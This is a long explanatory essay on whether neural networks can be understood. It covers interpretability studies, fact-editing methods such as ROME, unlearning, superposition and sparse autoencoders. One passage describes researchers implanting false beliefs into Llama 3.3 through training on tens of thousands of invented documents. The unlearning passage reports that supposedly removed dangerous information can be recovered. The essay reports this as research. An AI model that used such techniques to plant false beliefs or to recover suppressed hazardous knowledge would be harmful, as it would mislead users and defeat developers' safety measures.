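When networks get slightly larger, specialists start failing to understand them. In *AlgZoo*, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety, studied tiny networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They fully understand a network with 10 parameters, which handles lists of two numbers, and more or less understand one with 32, which handles lists of three. They have not managed to understand one with 432, which handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time, but they worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. For example, after the network reads 3, 1, 5, one neuron holds about 3, the largest number before the latest one, and another holds about 2, the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. The researchers also designed a more accurate network by hand, but they could not match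 most of the trained network's neurons to those in their design.

ARC sets a high standard for explanations, which must let someone deduce from the parameters how often the network is right, without testing it on examples. Guest and colleagues don't have to accept that standard. But all 432 parameters would fit on one page, and each neuron does only simple arithmetic, so if understanding one unit were enough to understand many, this network should have been easy to explain.

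### Beating a chess engine

A. H. Zakai, a Google software engineer with a doctorate in neural computation who blogs as kripken, replied to Guest and colleagues in June 2026. In *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*, Zakai uses chess to show why the method, the middle of Marr's three levels, matters.

Zakai's example is a traditional chess engine, which people wrote line by line. Its task is to pick the move most likely to win. At the lowest level it is code, perhaps in C++, running on a processor. The method between the task and the code could vary. The engine might look up positions in a stored list, or it might calculate several moves ahead and score the resulting positions, counting three points for a knight and five for a rook.

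Suppose you have bet money on beating this engine. Knowing that it plays chess doesn't help, and neither does having the computer in front of you. But if you know that the engine looks only three moves ahead, you can prepare a threat that takes four. If you know that it relies entirely on stored positions, you can play odd moves until it reaches a position it hasn't stored, and it will blunder.

A programmer chose how many moves ahead this engine looks, and you could find the number in the code. If the engine were a trained neural network instead, nobody would have chosen that number. The developers would have supplied positions and good moves without specifying whether the network should memorise or calculate. Even if they trained it only on games by someone who always looked two moves ahead, it might memorise those games and not look ahead at all. To find its weakness, they would have to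 test it or look inside it, just as an opponent would. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers of AI systems are almost always in this position.

The way an algorithm originated does not determine whether people can discover it, though some philosophers argue that it does. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) says that it is "not possible to know" which algorithm a deep network implements, because the algorithm develops during training. *Reading Made-Up Minds* compares training to a compiler, a program that turns readable source code into instructions for a machine. In training, the source is data, and no readable version of the resulting program ever existed. Nobody could write the parameters by hand, but that doesn't mean nobody can understand them. When engineers have a compiled program without its source, they use tools called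 decompilers to reconstruct how it works.

### Is the unknown part only data?

Guest and colleagues could reply that a chess network's weaknesses lie in the games it has stored. Zakai answers with a chess database that records who won from each position it holds. At first, it returns only these stored results. Its developer then adds a search for positions that aren't in the database. The program tries every continuation two moves deep and looks up the results. If they all favour one player, it reports a win for that player, and otherwise it reports a draw. Users can't tell whether an answer came from a stored game or from the search. Someone could study every game in the database without learning that the search exists or how deep it goes.

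The word "compressed" leads to the same difficulty, because there are many ways to compress data. The writer Ted Chiang, who in 2023 compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, imagined compressing a text file containing a million examples of arithmetic. The best way would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which would reproduce the examples and also solve problems that were never in the file. Chiang did not think that the language models of 2023 had reached this point, but his example shows that a compressed store of data can also be a general method for solving problems.

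The training data alone don't determine the method a network learns, either. Zakai notes that larger networks trained on the same chess games often play better than smaller ones. Guest and colleagues are right that the training data explain a great deal, but two networks trained on the same data can still handle a new position differently.

### What networks could compute in principle

Mathematicians have proved that a very wide variety of methods is possible. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* cites a 1989 result by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White that neural networks are universal approximators. Roughly, for any continuous function on a bounded range and any margin of error, some network with a single layer of units between input and output will match the function to within that margin across the whole range.

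The case of one input shows how. The output of a logistic unit with a very large weight jumps almost straight from 0 to 1 at a point set by the bias. Subtracting a unit that jumps at 0.31 from one that jumps at 0.30 gives a slice that is close to 1 between those points and close to 0 everywhere else. A hundred such slices cover the range from 0 to 1. Multiplying each slice by the value of *x*² at its centre and adding them all up approximates *x*² to within about 0.01, and thinner slices reduce the error further.

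The theorem shows that a network can do more than logistic regression, even though each of its units resembles logistic regression. It shows much less about real models. It proves that suitable parameters exist for some network, which may be enormous, but not that training will find them. It guarantees nothing outside the chosen range. It also doesn't show that networks use clever methods, since the hundred slices are a lookup table with a hundred entries.

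Zakai also relies on a stronger result, that language models are Turing complete, meaning they could carry out any computation that any computer can if they are large enough and run in a loop, with their output fed back in as input. The loop is necessary because a single pass through a model has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot repeat a step as often as a long calculation might require. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer work in such a loop, although they can handle only a limited length of text. Zakai says that all this holds only in principle. Nobody knows whether training can produce every kind of algorithm or only a small group of them, which Zakai considers one of the main gaps in our understanding of neural networks.

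### The "white box"

Robin K. Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, thinks researchers are mistaken to look for familiar concepts inside a network. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Hill replied to Matt Welsh's statement in the same magazine that nobody understands how large AI models work. Hill asks why people are puzzled when they can't find units for a wet nose, ears or fur in a network that recognises dogs. People may not know which features they use to recognise a dog. Perhaps they use its gait or the tilt of its head. Europeans once explained personality by blood, phlegm and two kinds of bile, and we would be astonished to find a unit for each of those in a network. Hill concludes that deep learning is a "data-gobbling number-crunching white box", and that it looks mysterious only when we force its results into our own concepts.

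Hill is right that a network need not use our concepts, and that failing to find a "wet nose" unit is no evidence of mystery. But it takes experiments to find out whether networks contain units or patterns that people can name, and the column does not report any. Hill also remarks that under a different paradigm we would recognise dogs by their DNA, which our senses cannot detect. That example weakens Hill's argument, because biologists discovered DNA and learned to explain a great deal with it. Unfamiliar features in a network might also turn out to be useful once researchers find them. A chess engine's search depth, for example, matters to its opponent even if nothing in the engine resembles a human idea.

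### A dispute about a word, and one about facts

Much of this disagreement is about the word "understand". In *Interpreting opacity*, William McNeill (2022) asks what explanation is missing when leading designers call a network opaque, even though people know everything that goes on inside it and usually what data went into it.

Zakai does not think that Guest and colleagues are misusing the word "understand". Anyone who understands one billiard ball in a sense understands a whole table of them. But physicists who already knew how single particles move still learned a great deal from statistical mechanics, the theory of how large numbers of them behave together. Similarly, Fermat's Last Theorem concerns an equation that a schoolchild can read, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. People understand language models in the sense that they know the rules. They don't yet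 know the important consequences of those rules, and only that knowledge would help anyone win the chess bet.

Guest and colleagues also make a factual claim, that neural networks "can only but provide correlations". Whether this is true depends on what counts as a correlation. Suppose two fair coin tosses are the inputs to XOR. The output is 1 half of the time whatever the first coin shows, and the same is true of the second, so neither coin on its own is correlated with the output. A network that computes XOR is doing more than adding up correlations between single inputs and the answer. If "correlation" covers any pattern that links the combined inputs to the output, then XOR is a correlation, but so is everything a pocket calculator does. Gyges grants that a language model is "just statistics", but says that this, like saying a river is just water, is not very informative.

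A more useful question is whether a trained network has learned a method that works on new cases, or only patterns that happened to hold in its training data. Some networks clearly have learned such a method. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its examples, then abruptly begins to answer new ones correctly. At the same time, the network usually becomes simpler by several measures, as if it had replaced a long list with a short rule. This is evidence against the idea that networks only store data. But researchers have seen grokking most clearly in small networks trained on tasks such as arithmetic, so it does not show how much of a large language model works this way.

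The evidence from large models is mixed. Zakai gave Claude a few lines from an imaginary fantasy novel about a man called Crevyzik, a name that surely appears nowhere in its training text, and Claude summarised the scene correctly. One explanation is that the model treats a character's name like a variable in algebra, so any name will do. Zakai thinks this is more likely than a purely statistical explanation, but doesn't consider it established. Zakai also cites a study in which Mirzadeh and colleagues changed details in school mathematics problems. The models they tested performed fairly well when the names changed, but significantly worse when the numbers did. Newer models may do better, but a system that had learned a fully general method for those problems would have performed just as well after either change.

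## Can a single fact be found and changed, as in a database?

If a language model only houses data, as Guest and colleagues claim, someone should be able to find and replace a single item in it. An article on Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, starts from the opposite premise, that networks are "neither databases, nor lookup tables". It concludes that nobody can explain precisely why an input produces one output and not another, though it also describes research that had begun to change this. Researchers have tried to edit single facts in language models as an engineer edits a row in a database, and these experiments can test both views.

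### Keys and values

Most of these attempts concentrate on the part of each layer that handles one position at a time, which researchers call the feed-forward block. These blocks contain about two-thirds of a standard model's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a kind of memory. Each neuron has a list of parameters for the numbers coming in, its key *k*, and another list for what it passes on, its value *v*. For an input *x*, the block computes

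output = *f*(*x* · *k*₁) *v*₁ + *f*(*x* · *k*₂) *v*₂ + …

Here *f*(*x* · *k*) is the neuron's activation, a weighted sum of its inputs with negative results replaced by zero. The better the input matches a neuron's key, the more of that neuron's value goes into the output. A feed-forward block therefore returns a weighted mixture of values, unlike a database query, which returns only the rows that match.

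Geva and colleagues examined a model with 16 layers of 4,096 such neurons, trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. The values were harder to read. In the upper layers, a value's highest-scoring token matched the token that followed its key's strongest example in at most 3.5% of cases, though chance would give only 0.0004%.

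A typical input, however, activated hundreds of neurons in every layer. In at least 68% of cases, the block's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. The neurons therefore did not each hold an answer, as a row in a database does. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports the reading of neurons as memories by comparing them with sparse autoencoders, a specialised tool for finding patterns that people can name.

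### Tracing a fact

A neuron that responds to television shows is still a long way from a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that matter when a model completes a particular statement, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", with "Seattle". They used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and a method they called causal tracing. It requires three runs on the same prompt:

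1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model loses information about which building the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activations at one layer and one position, then let the calculation continue. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, those activations carried something that the answer depends on.

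Repeating the last run for every layer and position gives a map of where the information travels. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activations at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 of those points. Activations near the end of the calculation also mattered, as expected, because the model's answer comes from there, but the strong effect so much earlier was a new finding.

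Most of the early effect came from the feed-forward blocks. Restoring only their contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's at the same token recovered 1.6. When Meng and colleagues restored activations in the lowest layers but kept the feed-forward blocks corrupted, the restoration stopped working. They concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks retrieve facts about the Space Needle when the model reaches the end of that name, and that attention later copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

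### Writing a new fact

Meng and colleagues tested this account by trying to overwrite facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats one table of parameters in a feed-forward block, *W*, as a memory that turns a key *k* into a value *Wk*. To make the memory return a new value *v* for that key, a simplified version of the method replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

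The correction, *v* − *Wk*, is the difference between the value we want and the value the memory returns now. Multiplying it by *k*ᵀ spreads it over the table so that it takes effect when the input resembles *k*. Dividing by *k*ᵀ*k*, the sum of the squares of the numbers in *k*, gives it the right size.

Suppose *W* has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns every key unchanged. We want the key (1, 0), which might stand for the Space Needle, to return (0, 1). The correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and *k*ᵀ*k* is 1, so the formula adds a table with the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The new table has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 0).

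The key (0.6, 0.8) might stand for another tower. Before the edit, the memory returned (0.6, 0.8) for this key. The first row of the new table now gives 0 and the second gives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the memory returns (0, 1.4). We unintentionally changed the second tower because its key overlaps with the first one. Only a key at right angles to (1, 0), such as (0, 1), keeps its old value. At most two keys made of two numbers can be at right angles to each other, and at most 4,096 keys made of 4,096 numbers can be, so if a memory holds more facts than that, some of their keys must overlap. In a database, each row has its own place on the disk, so writing to one row does not alter another.

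The full version of ROME reduces this interference by estimating from Wikipedia text which directions are common among other keys and steering the change away from them. It finds *k* by averaging the activations that the subject's name produces after 50 random snippets of text, and finds *v* by searching for a value that makes the model give the new answer.

Meng and colleagues used their editing method to insert 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary retraining on the new statement cut that figure to 40.4%. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model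 wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy.

Even a successful edit of this kind works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" does not change how it completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in". Correcting both takes two edits, whereas a database can answer both questions from one row.

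### Where the fact is and where the edit works

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as evidence that tracing had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then editing each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits there should work best.

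Edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. In most layers, the tracing result had almost no correlation with the edit's success, and at layer 6, the one ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation was slightly negative. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%. ROME worked well at almost every layer tested, although tracing placed many of the facts outside the range of layers people usually edit. The pattern was similar when the researchers erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them.

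Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because each layer adds its result to a running total. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer, just as filtering out a microphone's hum at the amplifier doesn't show that the hum began there. Tracing finds where information passes through the model, which may not be the best place to change it.

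This removes one argument that a fact is stored in one distinct place, but the tracing results still show that the middle feed-forward blocks matter on average. Hase and colleagues tested only small models and short English statements, and they think that understanding a model's insides will probably help someone edit it eventually. For now, their experiment is a good example of achieving one of the five achievements without another, because researchers could change a model's answer without knowing where it came from.

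### What ought to follow from an edit

According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers have traditionally judged an edit by whether it works on the original prompt, carries over to paraphrases, and leaves unrelated prompts alone. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that these tests are not enough, because changing one fact can change others. For example, when Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the league he plays in changes too.

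Cohen and colleagues wrote six kinds of test for such consequences. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, for example, the model should also name that brother as a sibling of "the founder of Paisley Park Records", who was Prince, and should still name Prince's mother correctly. The researchers counted only edits that had worked and only questions on facts the model already knew. The methods' average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. They did well when a question used another name for the same person. But after ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model correctly answered only 37.6% of the questions about other facts on the same subject that the edit should have left unchanged.

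The researchers got the best results by leaving the model's parameters unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points on LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters. So the model could often work out the consequences of a fact it had just read, and much of the problem was how ROME had inserted the fact.

Databases do not automatically update the consequences of a changed fact either. If an engineer stores each player's team in one table and his league in another, changing Messi's team will leave him listed in the French league. A well-designed database avoids this by storing only the team and looking up the league from it. The designer of a database decides which facts it stores and which it derives, but nobody has a list of which are which for a language model. The problem is still open. *Revisiting Ripple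 Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) finds that existing methods mostly deal either with changes that should spread or with damage to neighbouring facts, but not with both together.

### Editing under ordinary conditions

By the mid-2020s, papers on editing were reporting success rates of around 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that three models had answered wrongly, used six editing methods to insert the right answers, and then asked the questions again in the normal way. The average success rate on one model, a version of Llama 2, was 38.5%.

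They traced the gap to how researchers had scored the edits. The usual test supplied the correct tokens as the model went along. If the right answer was "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that got "Wilhelm" wrong still received it before having to produce "Conrad". The test also stopped the model once its answer was as long as the right one. When allowed to finish, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. One of the six methods scored only 1.2%, which pulled the average below the scores of the better methods. ROME scored 58.5%, compared with 95.5% under the old scoring.

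Repeated editing gave much worse results. After 1,000 edits in a row, ROME's success rate was 0.1% in all three models, and the models also lost almost all of the unrelated knowledge that the researchers checked. A form of ordinary retraining had the highest success rate, about 40%. When Yang and colleagues made edits in batches with a related method, each new batch damaged the earlier ones, as one would expect if the keys overlap.

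Some later methods tolerate more edits. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance after up to 2 million edits, although it did not run its wider evaluation on models edited that many times. The result is evidence that the collapse Yang and colleagues saw is caused by particular editing methods rather than by a general property of networks.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far an edit affects a model's other answers. They tried to make the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 treat 24 false statements as true. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They then gave the model tasks that depend on the claim only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME, did poorly throughout, though the researchers had to break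 each false story into single sentences to use it.

Further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks that presented the claim as true, worked much better. The model used the false temperature in its code and usually kept to it when another model argued against it. Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The more reliable way to change a fact was therefore further training, the same process by which the model had learned its facts, and this doesn't require knowing where any fact is stored.

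### Deleting a fact

Deleting a row from a database often leaves the old data on the disk until something overwrites it, but an engineer can find that data and wipe it. Developers try to remove dangerous or private information from a model with methods known as unlearning. These methods can also leave the information behind, and developers have no equivalent way to find it and wipe it.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on other facts from the set, chosen so that nobody could guess them from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the parameters.

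*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that a simple calculation could still read supposedly forgotten information from a model's activations, and *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that unlearning may suppress knowledge instead of removing it. In the networks that *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined, erased knowledge came back after further training on unrelated data, because the networks tended to return to their original way of encoding it. The paper leaves it to future work to determine whether large commercial models behave this way.

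A model can also reconstruct a missing fact from others. If researchers delete the link between a woman and her aunt, the model can still infer it if it has the names of the woman's mother and her mother's sister. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports much deeper forgetting when researchers also remove such supporting facts. The same problem occurs in a database, where a company that erases its customers' ages but keeps their dates of birth can still calculate the ages.

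### Addresses by design

Training does not normally store each fact in a place that is easy to find, but developers can change how they train a model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes methods that confine what a model learns about a chosen subject, such as biology, to a reserved set of parameters, which developers can then remove. With one older method of this kind, the fully trained model was only about as good as a model trained on loosely filtered text had been a fifth of the way through training.

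*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to existing models made of many interchangeable blocks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. Training on text about the unwanted subject changes only a set of removable experts and the component that chooses between experts. The model processes all other text without the removable experts, so training does not push the original experts to retain information about the subject. With these methods, researchers can control where a model stores a whole subject, but not where it stores a single fact.

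Researchers have come closer to finding and changing single facts in very small models. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) shows how to calculate the parameters of a feed-forward block directly from a list of facts, without the usual training. In a one-layer model, the researchers could replace this block with one that stored different facts. The model then gave the new facts accurately, and its loss on other text rose by only about 3%. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) adds mathematical guarantees for such blocks, but nobody has yet extended the analysis to blocks in ordinary trained models.

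At least one released model contains a lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A fixed formula turns the last few tokens of the text into row numbers, and the model fetches those rows. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such tables in two of its layers. An engineer can calculate exactly which rows the model will fetch for the phrase "New York". But the rows contain numbers set by training, different phrases can share a row, and the model uses more or less of what it fetches depending on the context. The table is also organised by wording, so "the capital of France" and "the French seat of government" lead to different rows, and no single row holds the fact about Paris.

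### Different from a database, but not closed to study

The philosopher Céline Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) takes up Martin Davies's idea of tacit knowledge, which describes what such models contain better than "database" or "black box" does. A database has explicit knowledge, because it retrieves a stored statement and uses it. At the other extreme, a system may merely behave as if it followed a rule. A system with tacit knowledge has no statement that anyone could read off, but some internal structure is responsible for a whole group of related answers, so changing that structure changes them together.

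Budding considers ROME preliminary evidence that some models have knowledge of this kind, because one edit usually changed the answers to paraphrases and left most other answers unchanged. Budding adds that the structure behind a fact may extend over several layers, which would fit what Hase and colleagues found. The tests by Cohen and colleagues suggest that a model uses the same structure for different names for a person and different wordings of a question, but much less often for the conclusions that a human reader would draw from the fact.

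Hackaday is therefore right that large language models are not databases, but it does not follow that they are unknowable. Researchers learned by experiment that models blend their memories, that several layers can supply the same fact, and that edits spill over to related facts. The claim that networks only store data also needs qualifying, since LLaMA could often work out the consequences of a fact it had just read. Nobody can print out everything a large model has stored, or guarantee that a deleted fact is gone. Those gaps are serious, particularly for privacy and safety, but none of these experiments gives a reason to think they are permanent. The overlap between facts suggests that a neuron is the wrong unit to examine when looking for a fact.

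## Does a model divide into parts that each mean something?

Interpretability researchers first tried to identify what each neuron responded to. If each neuron responded to one kind of thing, they could list what a model had learned by going through its neurons one at a time. In the early 2020s much of the field decided this wouldn't work and began looking for other units. In October 2026 a researcher who had helped bring about that change wrote that he and others had misread the evidence for it.

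### The cat and car neuron

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that Google developed in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues treated its neurons as building blocks and traced how they connect. But one neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated. Such a neuron is hard to use in an explanation, because if a later neuron takes a large input from it, the parameters don't show whether the network is detecting cats or cars.

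The language model neurons that Geva and colleagues examined also responded to several patterns each, 3.6 on average, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Its author says that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found polysemantic ones, but warns against confusing this observation with its most popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis.

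### More features than neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. Consider a tiny network with two neurons that has to keep track of cats, cars and boats. It can't give each of them a neuron, but it can give each a direction in the plane whose axes are the two neurons' activations. If the directions are 120 degrees apart, they are

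cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers and adds the products. A picture of a cat produces the activations (1, 0), so reading "cat" gives 1. Reading "car" gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and so does reading "boat". Those two results should be zero, and the next layer can correct them by replacing negative numbers with zero.

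A picture of a cat and a car produces the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87). "Cat" and "car" each read as 0.5, half their proper strength. If the picture also contains a boat, the three directions cancel out to (0, 0), the same result as for an empty picture. The arrangement is tolerable only if the features seldom occur together. If each appears independently in one picture in a thousand, any given two appear together in one in a million.

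Both neurons in this network are polysemantic. The first changes its activation for all three features, and the second for cars and boats. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes experiments by Anthropic in which small networks did learn to arrange three concepts on two neurons as a triangle. In another experiment, a network had 30 neurons for 400 features.

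Large models have room for far more directions, because most directions in a long list of numbers are nearly at right angles to one another. With 4,096 numbers, two directions chosen at random typically interfere by about 1/64, or 0.016, instead of 0.5. If a network can tolerate interference of about that size, the number of directions it can use grows exponentially with the length of the list.

A neuron can also be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. Suppose a network has to track only cats and cars, and uses the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each neuron responds to both, but the directions are at right angles, so reading one feature doesn't pick up the other. A researcher could rotate the axes to get one feature per axis, which is impossible with superposition because there are more features than axes. A network might also use a single concept that the researcher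 doesn't recognise. A commenter on the post imagined someone who knows little thermodynamics studying a part of a model that tracks entropy. That part responds more when a system is warmer, but also when two gases mix, so the researcher would conclude that it has two unrelated meanings.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features do share neurons, researchers have to separate them before they can study them. Since 2023 the most popular tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It receives a list of activations *x* from the model and gives each feature in the dictionary a strength *fᵢ*, which is zero or positive. It then tries to rebuild *x* from the features' directions *dᵢ*:

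*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Researchers run the original model on a large amount of text, record its activations and use gradient descent to adjust the autoencoder, leaving the model itself unchanged. In the standard version, the autoencoder's training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first part measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. The second part is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, so that only a few features describe each list of activations and a person can read the result. The number *λ* sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up for a shorter description.

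Suppose *λ* is 0.2, and the model's activations are exactly the "cat" direction with a strength of 1. If the dictionary contains that direction, the autoencoder minimises (1 − *f*)² + 0.2*f*. The minimum is at *f* = 0.9, slightly below the true strength. If the true strength is 0.05, the minimum is at *f* = 0, and the description leaves out the cat feature entirely. A small enough *λ* would restore it, but would also make more features active on every token. According to the Alignment Forum post, Google DeepMind researchers later got better results with a version that in effect rounds small amounts of interference to zero.

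Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied the method to a small one-layer language model. According to Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), a rater scored the model's neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The features from the autoencoder were much easier to interpret. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and extracted millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

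Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, thought that even an autoencoder with 13 million features had found only a small fraction of those in Claude. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he wrote that it had found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but that Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion, most of them very rare. A dictionary entry that is almost never used does little to improve an autoencoder, so training may never produce entries for these rare features. Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows only the brighter stars, and wrote that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

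People have since quoted this remark as a general verdict on interpretability. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, for instance, cites it as a sign of how pessimistic senior researchers had become. Olah was making a narrower claim about features too rare for the autoencoders of 2024. He qualified it with "barring significant breakthroughs" and called the search for a far more efficient method the critical open question, so the remark describes what was impractical at the time, not what is impossible. It also depends on a model having a separate feature for each coffee shop, but a model might instead combine features for streets, neighbourhoods and types of business.

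Sparse autoencoders had problems besides rare features. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an overview from September 2026, recounts that as feature maps grew larger, their features became vaguer, the maps differed from one another, and results in practical tasks were weak. Researchers had also adopted the tool even though, according to Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), no one had yet measured how the activations for different concepts differ between an autoencoder and the model it describes.

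### A different reading of the same neuron

Nick Cammarata, who helped to write *Zoom In*, argues in a 2026 essay that the field gave up on neurons too early. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability research and so has a commercial interest in good news about it. He had looked hundreds of times at the pictures that activate the cat and car neuron before he spent a few seconds asking what they had in common and saw a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a similar point.

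Almost any two things have something in common, so the new description needs a test on other pictures, and it does fairly well. The neuron also responds to fox faces, the corner of a pool table and V-shaped flames, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes lower its activation. None of this would follow from "cats and cars". Cammarata says InceptionV1 has over a hundred neurons of this kind, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. The neuron does still detect cats and cars, which the V shape connects, and he revised the essay on 30 October to make that clear, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

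*Zoom In* also presented a circuit, a set of connected neurons, as its example of superposition. In that circuit, information about cars seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car information there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that he doesn't know of another published circuit of the same kind.

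The last layer of InceptionV1 was a bigger problem, because almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes later developed to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of the retrained network easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons probably hadn't caused the confusion, since the changes removed it without making the network larger.

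Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had several for particular kinds. The superposition hypothesis predicts instead that a smaller network would pack more unrelated things into each neuron. This finding is probably the essay's best evidence, though it comes from image networks and he was judging what counts as interpretable.

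Cammarata accepts that some neurons respond to more than one thing. He attributes most of this remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops offshoots during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is a small one from the last, though the combination might seem arbitrary to anyone who saw only the finished neuron.

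Sometimes a neuron seems to respond to unrelated things because the researcher has missed the connection between them. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that mostly responded to "pr" but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. The strings were text encoded in Base64, and when he decoded them, they contained "pr" words. Many neurons have meanings that are easy to recognise but hard to guess in advance. One responds to a feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one.

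If Cammarata is right, a neuron with several triggers is still much easier to study than a neuron in superposition. Superposition lets a network combine features in many almost equally good ways, so learning that a neuron responds to cats would not help a researcher guess what else it responds to. With recursive generalization, a researcher who knows a neuron's main trigger knows where to look for the others.

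### What the percentages measure

The essay's most widely quoted result comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

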